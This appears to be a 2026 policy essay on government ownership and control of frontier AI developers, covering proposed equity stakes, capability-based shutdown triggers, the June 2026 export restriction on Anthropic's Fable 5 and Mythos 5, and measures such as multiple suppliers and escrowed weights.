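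OpenAI had proposed a Public Wealth Fund to which it and other AI companies would donate shares, while Anthropic was "sitting it out", according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). By July OpenAI was discussing a government stake of 5 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the talks very preliminary and reported that OpenAI hoped other developers would give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump Accounts, a government programme of investment accounts for children. That choice would affect how much control the government gained, because officials running a fund could vote its shares as a block, while millions of families with a few shares each would have almost no influence over the company.

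Anthropic supports sharing the proceeds of AI, but it has kept the state out of its plans. It published a paper in favour of giving everyone a capital account. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. In October the company announced that it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wholly own the fund and that its board can add 2 per cent of the company's shares for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

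The public would have no direct say in how Anthropic's fund spends its money. The company has not decided who will benefit or how transparent the fund will be, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Elon Musk responded by recommending giving shares directly to the public. He promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America" in 2027, a gift that The National valued at about $10.7 billion.

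| Proposal | Share of the company | Who would hold the shares | What had come of it by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% | The government, with votes and board seats | Congress had not passed it |
| OpenAI's offer | 5% | A public fund or household accounts | No completed government stake announced |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5%, possibly rising | A company that Anthropic owns | Anthropic had announced it, subject to shareholders' approval |

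In the autumn, Trump had still not ruled out government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. When TIME asked him about them, he said "I might", CoinGape reports. OpenAI raised about $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) names a group from the United Arab Emirates among the investors, but not the US government. An Abu Dhabi investment firm had also put money into Anthropic, and a Saudi company into xAI. These foreign holdings could give officials a reason to seek a share for the government. The government got its golden share in U.S. Steel because a foreign company wanted to buy the steelmaker, and an AI developer that sought a much larger foreign investment might face a similar demand.

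OpenAI may also find it harder to refuse government money than it did in June. It had hoped to raise at least $30 billion in the autumn round but cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors worried about how long the industry could sustain its spending. It has also delayed selling shares to the public. If private investors become more reluctant, OpenAI could end up in much the same position as Intel, a strategically important company that needs money from a government that wants shares in return.

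### The case against public stakes

The R Street Institute opposes both full nationalization and small government shareholdings. It expects companies with a government shareholder to spend more effort pleasing officials than customers, and it fears that politicians would influence what AI models tell people. In the institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer adds that a partly government-owned company might ask taxpayers for a bailout if an AI bubble burst. David Sacks has warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that is already under way. NetChoice, an industry association, calls government stakes and forced partnerships a departure from the free-market policies that made American technology successful.

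The Illinois steel plant is good evidence for the institute's fear of political interference, but the government's influence there came from a golden share with special powers. A 5 per cent stake without such powers might give politicians less influence than they already have. The government owned no part of Anthropic when it excluded the company from defence work or restricted its exports. Ruling out government ownership would therefore leave AI developers exposed to most of the government actions they have faced so far. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* recommends that Congress limit agencies' existing powers as well as reject federal stakes.

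Sandler is more sympathetic to the administration's aims but doubts that its deals are legal. He argues that the departments involved have no explicit authority to spend public money on shares in listed companies, and he expects a lawsuit eventually. Donated shares would avoid the spending problem, though officials would presumably still need legal authority to hold and vote them. He also warns that a state-backed champion has a strong incentive to stifle competitors. If the government owned a stake in OpenAI but not in its competitors, it would profit when customers left Anthropic for OpenAI, and other developers could reasonably doubt that it would regulate them fairly.

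### Would a voluntary stake prevent a seizure?

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it damages that company. At OpenAI's November valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $62.5 billion. A government order that cut OpenAI's value by a fifth would cost the government $12.5 billion on paper, more than 60 times the ceiling on the company's 2025 Pentagon agreement. No official would lose that money personally, but a president who boasts about his gains on Intel might want to avoid having to explain such a loss.

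The stake would barely lower the cost of a full takeover. At market value, the remaining 95 per cent would still cost the government almost $1.19 trillion.

A donated stake could also reduce the political pressure for a seizure. Some people want the state to own AI companies because they expect a handful of investors to become immensely rich while others lose their jobs, and a public fund would partly address that complaint. The fund wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to private control of a dangerous technology. Sanders wants votes and board seats as well as money, and a small passive holding wouldn't give the public either form of control.

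The greater risk to a company's independence comes from the special rights attached to the shares. A golden share in an AI developer could, for example, let the Pentagon stop the company from withdrawing a model from classified networks. That would remove the danger that alarmed the department about Anthropic in early 2026. The government would have less to gain from seizing the company, so the company might be safer, but only because it had already given up the right to refuse. With further consent rights over model releases or usage restrictions, officials could control most of what they cared about while private shareholders kept paying for the research.

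A company could try to negotiate a passive stake and a promise that the government would not take more, but Intel's filing shows why the company couldn't rely on that promise. The Commerce Department can change Intel's agreement unilaterally to comply with future federal laws, and Intel warns that it might not be able to enforce a contract against the government. No other agency has promised to support the deal or refrain from obstructing it. An AI developer that gave shares to a Treasury fund would have the same problem if it later fell out with the Pentagon.

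## Does early integration weaken a later trigger for state control?

The public can't be sure that a government will keep a promise to step in, any more than a company can be sure of a promise to leave it alone. Suppose Congress passes a law that requires the government to take a model out of service for three months of tests if it proves able to carry out a major cyberattack without human help. When the law passes, agencies hardly use one developer's models. Three years later, they depend on them, and testers find that the latest version can carry out such an attack. Applying the law would now hurt the model's users in government, including the officials who have to apply it. Intelligence analysts would lose the tool that sorts their reports, and some offices no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand.

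Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-month halt would prevent harm worth 2. If the model gives agencies a service worth 4 a year, they lose 1 during the halt, so it is worthwhile. Once the service is worth 20 a year, they lose 5, and a sensible official would look for a way round the law. But the danger may have grown too. If the halt would now prevent harm worth 8, the official should go ahead despite the disruption. Integration defeats the trigger only if the government's loss from a halt grows to exceed the harm the halt would prevent.

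### Promises that governments break

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and their simplest example is a flood plain. A government would rather nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. But people know that once there are enough houses, protecting them will be worth the money, so they build, and the government pays for the levees. The government does what is best at each stage and ends up with a result it didn't want. It could have avoided this with a law against building on the flood plain.

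A developer that expects officials to waive a halt can get its models into as many agencies as possible before the models cross the threshold that triggers one. Agencies that expect a waiver have little reason to keep an alternative ready, which makes officials more likely to grant it.

Governments face a similar difficulty with banks that are "too big to fail". In 1984 Continental Illinois, one of the largest American banks, lost the confidence of its lenders. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation normally insured deposits up to $100,000, but it promised to protect all of Continental's depositors and general creditors because it feared that other banks would fail too. The government also took about 80 per cent of the bank's shares and replaced its top managers.

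Congress later gave bank regulators a trigger in a 1991 law. They generally have 90 days to close or take charge of a bank once its tangible equity, roughly the owners' own money, falls to 2 per cent of its assets. The law also required the FDIC to deal with failed banks in the cheapest way, unless doing so would endanger the whole financial system. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, regulators took it over and used that exception to protect even its uninsured depositors, but not its shareholders.

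In both cases the government went back on its promise to let large depositors lose money, and it took over the bank anyway. The same could happen with AI. As agencies rely more on a model, a trigger that takes it out of service becomes harder to apply, but one that puts officials in charge and keeps it running may become easier to apply, as long as the developer's staff stay. An executive who hopes government work will keep a future trigger from being used might therefore avoid a shutdown but still lose the company.

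### How a developer could become entrenched

A firm is entrenched when its position is so hard to undo that a government no longer applies a rule it would otherwise apply. No frontier developer has clearly reached that point. There is reasonable evidence that several things make a developer harder to remove, but the claim that officials would therefore tolerate a dangerous model is conjecture.

Security approvals limit how many companies can replace one that officials suspend. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months, so an unvetted developer cannot help in an emergency. The Pentagon now has agreements with three other developers for classified work, which weakens this effect considerably. This is a guess, but officials who approved a model might also hesitate to call it unsafe, because they would have to explain why they approved it.

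The evidence is strongest for the integration of models with agency data and software. Even when Trump was furious with Anthropic, he gave the Pentagon six months to remove Claude, and the job took longer. A trigger that required an immediate halt would have met the same obstacle. Yet in June 2026 Trump directed national-security agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). If agencies build more systems on these models now, removing them later will probably take longer.

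Staff habits are harder to measure. People who have used a tool for a year may lose the skills it replaced, though nobody has shown that this would change a decision about a dangerous model. Demand from staff can make a rule harder to enforce. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos despite the Pentagon's blacklist. By June, agencies were clamouring for new AI tools, but the White House had not said how they could use them, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*. But those agencies wanted a new and unusually powerful tool, so their demand doesn't show that they would be unable to give up one they already relied on.

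People also move between government and the developers. Caroline Zier went from the Pentagon to OpenAI, where she leads work on limits for military AI. Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who also worked in the Obama White House, will be its first chief global affairs officer. In 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels.

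Research on banking gives limited support to the suspicion that officials give former colleagues warnings or waivers they wouldn't give strangers. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict. We would expect this if banks hire people who understand the rules, but not if regulators go easy on future employers. We don't know whether AI will follow the same pattern.

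Developers may have the most influence when they advise officials on where to set the thresholds. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements already asked them to forecast risks from future models. After the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, the company began drafting a standard for judging how serious jailbreaks are, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, a jailbreak would score higher if it:

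- gave the user abilities well beyond those of existing tools;
- worked for many kinds of attack;
- took little effort to turn into an attack;
- was easy to find.

These criteria are sensible. But Anthropic says weaker models could do everything described in the report that alarmed officials, so that report would have scored low on its own first criterion.

Officials may have no better source of advice than the developers. According to an analysis in The Conversation, cited by TechSpot, governments lack the independent data, infrastructure and expertise to evaluate AI models. Anthropic has offered the US government staff, computing power and testing tools. That would improve the tests, but officials would also be relying on Anthropic's help to judge Anthropic's products. They could set thresholds that suit developers even if everyone involved is honest. There is no public evidence that this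 has happened.

### The export restriction of June 2026

The export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest the government has come to acting on a capability trigger. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards for general use, and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

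| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed an order setting up voluntary tests of new models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive raised concerns about Fable 5 with the White House |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone |
| 19 June | Some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5 |
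| 26 June | The department let selected companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifted the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access |

The restriction followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in the Politico article *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model before they imposed the controls. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was reportedly answering a government request for feedback.

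There is still disagreement about how dangerous the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known. The company, which had an obvious interest in the result, later reported that every other model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. Kachwala, a Reuters reporter, quotes a critic of the restriction as saying that Anthropic and the company that flagged the problem disagreed about how serious it was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem.

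No published rule said that such a finding would lead to a restriction, so officials used their discretion rather than applying a trigger. Trump's order of 2 June had expressly avoided creating a licensing system. TechSpot suggests the government used the restriction to force cooperation it couldn't compel under the voluntary scheme. It also writes that Anthropic had launched Fable 5 without briefing officials first. Anthropic says the US government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

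American agencies could in principle have kept using both models, but they lost access when Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cites a US official's claim that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own networks to find weaknesses, had lost Mythos. It also reports that the affected NSA staff may still have been able to use earlier versions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, had received the older Mythos Preview only days before the restriction, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the new models while it was still testing them.

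Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave security reasons for lifting the controls. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's department had assessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future models. According to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if the company broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

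The government was also under pressure from Congress and investors. Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June to ask, among other things, who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Investors warned that the freeze was giving Chinese competitors time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out of Claude*.

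Agencies' need for the models may also have helped end the restriction. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) lists government agencies among the users who regained access first. Pressure from agencies could explain this order, but so could officials trusting a short list of vetted users more than the general public, which is close to the reason Lutnick gave. There is no public evidence that agencies' dependence on the models ended the restriction.

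The case is a poor test of entrenchment, because agencies had had access to Mythos 5 for only three days and could return to older models. But it does show that the government will act quickly against a new product from a company whose help it wants. A trigger is probably easiest to apply before agencies have rebuilt their work around the model.

Government control over releases can also make integration happen sooner. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in June to a short list of government-approved partners. If agencies are on such lists, they can start building on a model before the public can use it. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making this process permanent. In August, a group of senators wrote to the administration asking for a "public, durable,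 and technically grounded framework" (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

### The White House accord and Amodei's proposal

The administration's next step was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these measures gives the government the power to halt a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

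Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that voluntary promises aren't enough, because one company that goes back on them can endanger the public. On 30 November he asked Congress for five rules, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, including models they train or use only internally.
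2. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using an advanced new model to improve future ones.
5. The government could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

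The fifth rule is a trigger, but it would partly avoid the time inconsistency problem, because blocking a new model leaves agencies with the ones they already use. Officials would find losing a hoped-for upgrade easier to accept than losing a working system. They might still want an exemption during a war or when a rival country was about to release a better model. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that Amodei also wants Congress to tighten controls on chip exports. He argues that a longer lead over China would give American companies more room to be careful.

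Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of some of these rules. Its researchers must wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop future ones, except for safety work. It also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its behaviour. A company can change rules like these whenever it wants.

Like Sacks, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees regulatory capture in the proposal. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that rules aimed at developers with "armies of lawyers" let those developers shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could switch it off. The White House's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes the second complaint hard to dismiss.

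Amodei has answered part of this objection. In June he proposed limiting the government's power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he also asked for safeguards against political favouritism. A small newcomer wouldn't face rules for frontier models until it built one. But it would then have to pay for tests and evaluators just as it began to threaten the leaders, so the objection is still partly valid. The rules would also put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since a 90-day wait is a long time when the leaders are often only a few months apart.

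Investors didn't seem to mind Amodei's proposal. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he published it, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, or they may not have expected Congress to pass them. The shares were also recovering from a fall the week before, and Reuters reported the same day that the company was planning an announcement about encryption.

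Anthropic's requests don't fit the idea that AI companies court the government to escape its control. On 10 June Amodei wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of dangerous models (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New*). Two days later the government stopped Anthropic's own model. The company protested, but repeated that officials should have that power under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

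Its position is consistent if it wants to escape arbitrary power. A law with published thresholds would bind the company, but would also make it harder for officials to punish the company over a contract dispute. The law might also weaken the case for public ownership, since a government that can block a dangerous model has less need to own its maker. Amodei may simply believe that the technology is dangerous, as he has said for years. These motives are compatible. A developer that welcomes state control can also become entrenched, particularly if it helps set the thresholds.

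### How a government can keep its freedom to act

A government can make a trigger easier to apply by preparing to do without any one developer. The table uses the variables from the earlier deterrence model, where v is the value of the service, g is the gain from control, d is the disruption, and L is the legal and political cost.

| Measure | What it costs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Duplicate contracts, approvals and software work | Lowers v for each company, and usually g and d |
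| Portable data and workflows | Engineering time, and giving up features that only one supplier has | Lowers d and the switching cost |
| Replacement drills | Lost working time and some worse results during the drill | Improves officials' estimate of d, and lowers d once they fix the problems |
| Step-in rights | A higher price, and a trained team on standby | Lowers L, g and perhaps d |
| Escrowed weights | Secure storage, hardware, regular updates and a greater risk of theft | Lowers d and g, but only for the current model |
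| Public or open-weight models | Staff and computing power, with weaker performance or a very expensive training programme | Lowers v, g and d |

A second supplier could make the halt in the opening example worthwhile. Agencies lost 5 by going three months without the model, but they would lose only 1 if another company could take over four-fifths of the work. Preventing harm worth just 2 would then be enough to justify the halt. This doesn't work if the second company's model crosses the same threshold. American developers are so close in capability that this could happen before tests on the first model are finished. Keeping older models approved and running would be a cheap precaution, since they would probably be below the threshold.

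Portability means the agency keeps its data, instructions and test cases in a form that works with any supplier's model. The Pentagon has partly done this with GenAI.mil. But two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so officials can't know that a replacement works until they try it. In a drill, an office would switch off its main model for a day, and later for a week, and do its real work with the replacement. Drills should take place when a failure would do little harm.

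Written plans are cheaper than drills but less reliable. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made large banks write plans for their orderly failure. In 2016, regulators found that five of the eight most important American banks had plans that were not credible.

Step-in rights are contract terms that let a customer temporarily run a service when the supplier fails to. They could spare the government a court battle, because the developer would have agreed to them in advance. But a developer that earns little from government can easily refuse them. The government would also need people who could run the system without the developer's help, and such people are expensive and hard to find.

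With escrow, a third party holds a copy of the model's weights and gives it to the government if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer going bankrupt or cutting off service. The copy would soon be out of date, and spies would have one more place to steal the weights from. Escrow also wouldn't help if officials had halted the model because it was dangerous, since the copy would be just as dangerous.

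Agencies can keep using an open-weight model whatever its maker does. But some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and agencies would be reluctant to build classified systems on them. The government could train its own model instead, at enormous expense. It would then have to apply the trigger to itself, and officials might find it even harder to halt a project they had paid for and promoted.

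Some of these measures would also remove a developer's protection from seizure. In the earlier example of a cooperative supplier, v was 20, g was 0.2, d was 0.6 and L was 3, so the government would lose 11 by seizing the company. If escrow and portable workflows cut d to 0.1, the loss would shrink to 1. If step-in rights then cut L to 1, the government would gain 1. However, a government that already had a copy of the model and the right to run it would gain less by owning the company, and if that lowered g to 0.1, seizure would again be a loss. A developer therefore has some reason to resist these clauses, but they don't necessarily make a takeover more likely.

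All these measures cost money every year but help only when something goes wrong. An agency that has never lost its main model will be tempted to cancel the substitute, especially if the supplier offers a discount for doing so. Congress could bar agencies from using a frontier model for critical work until they have tested a replacement.
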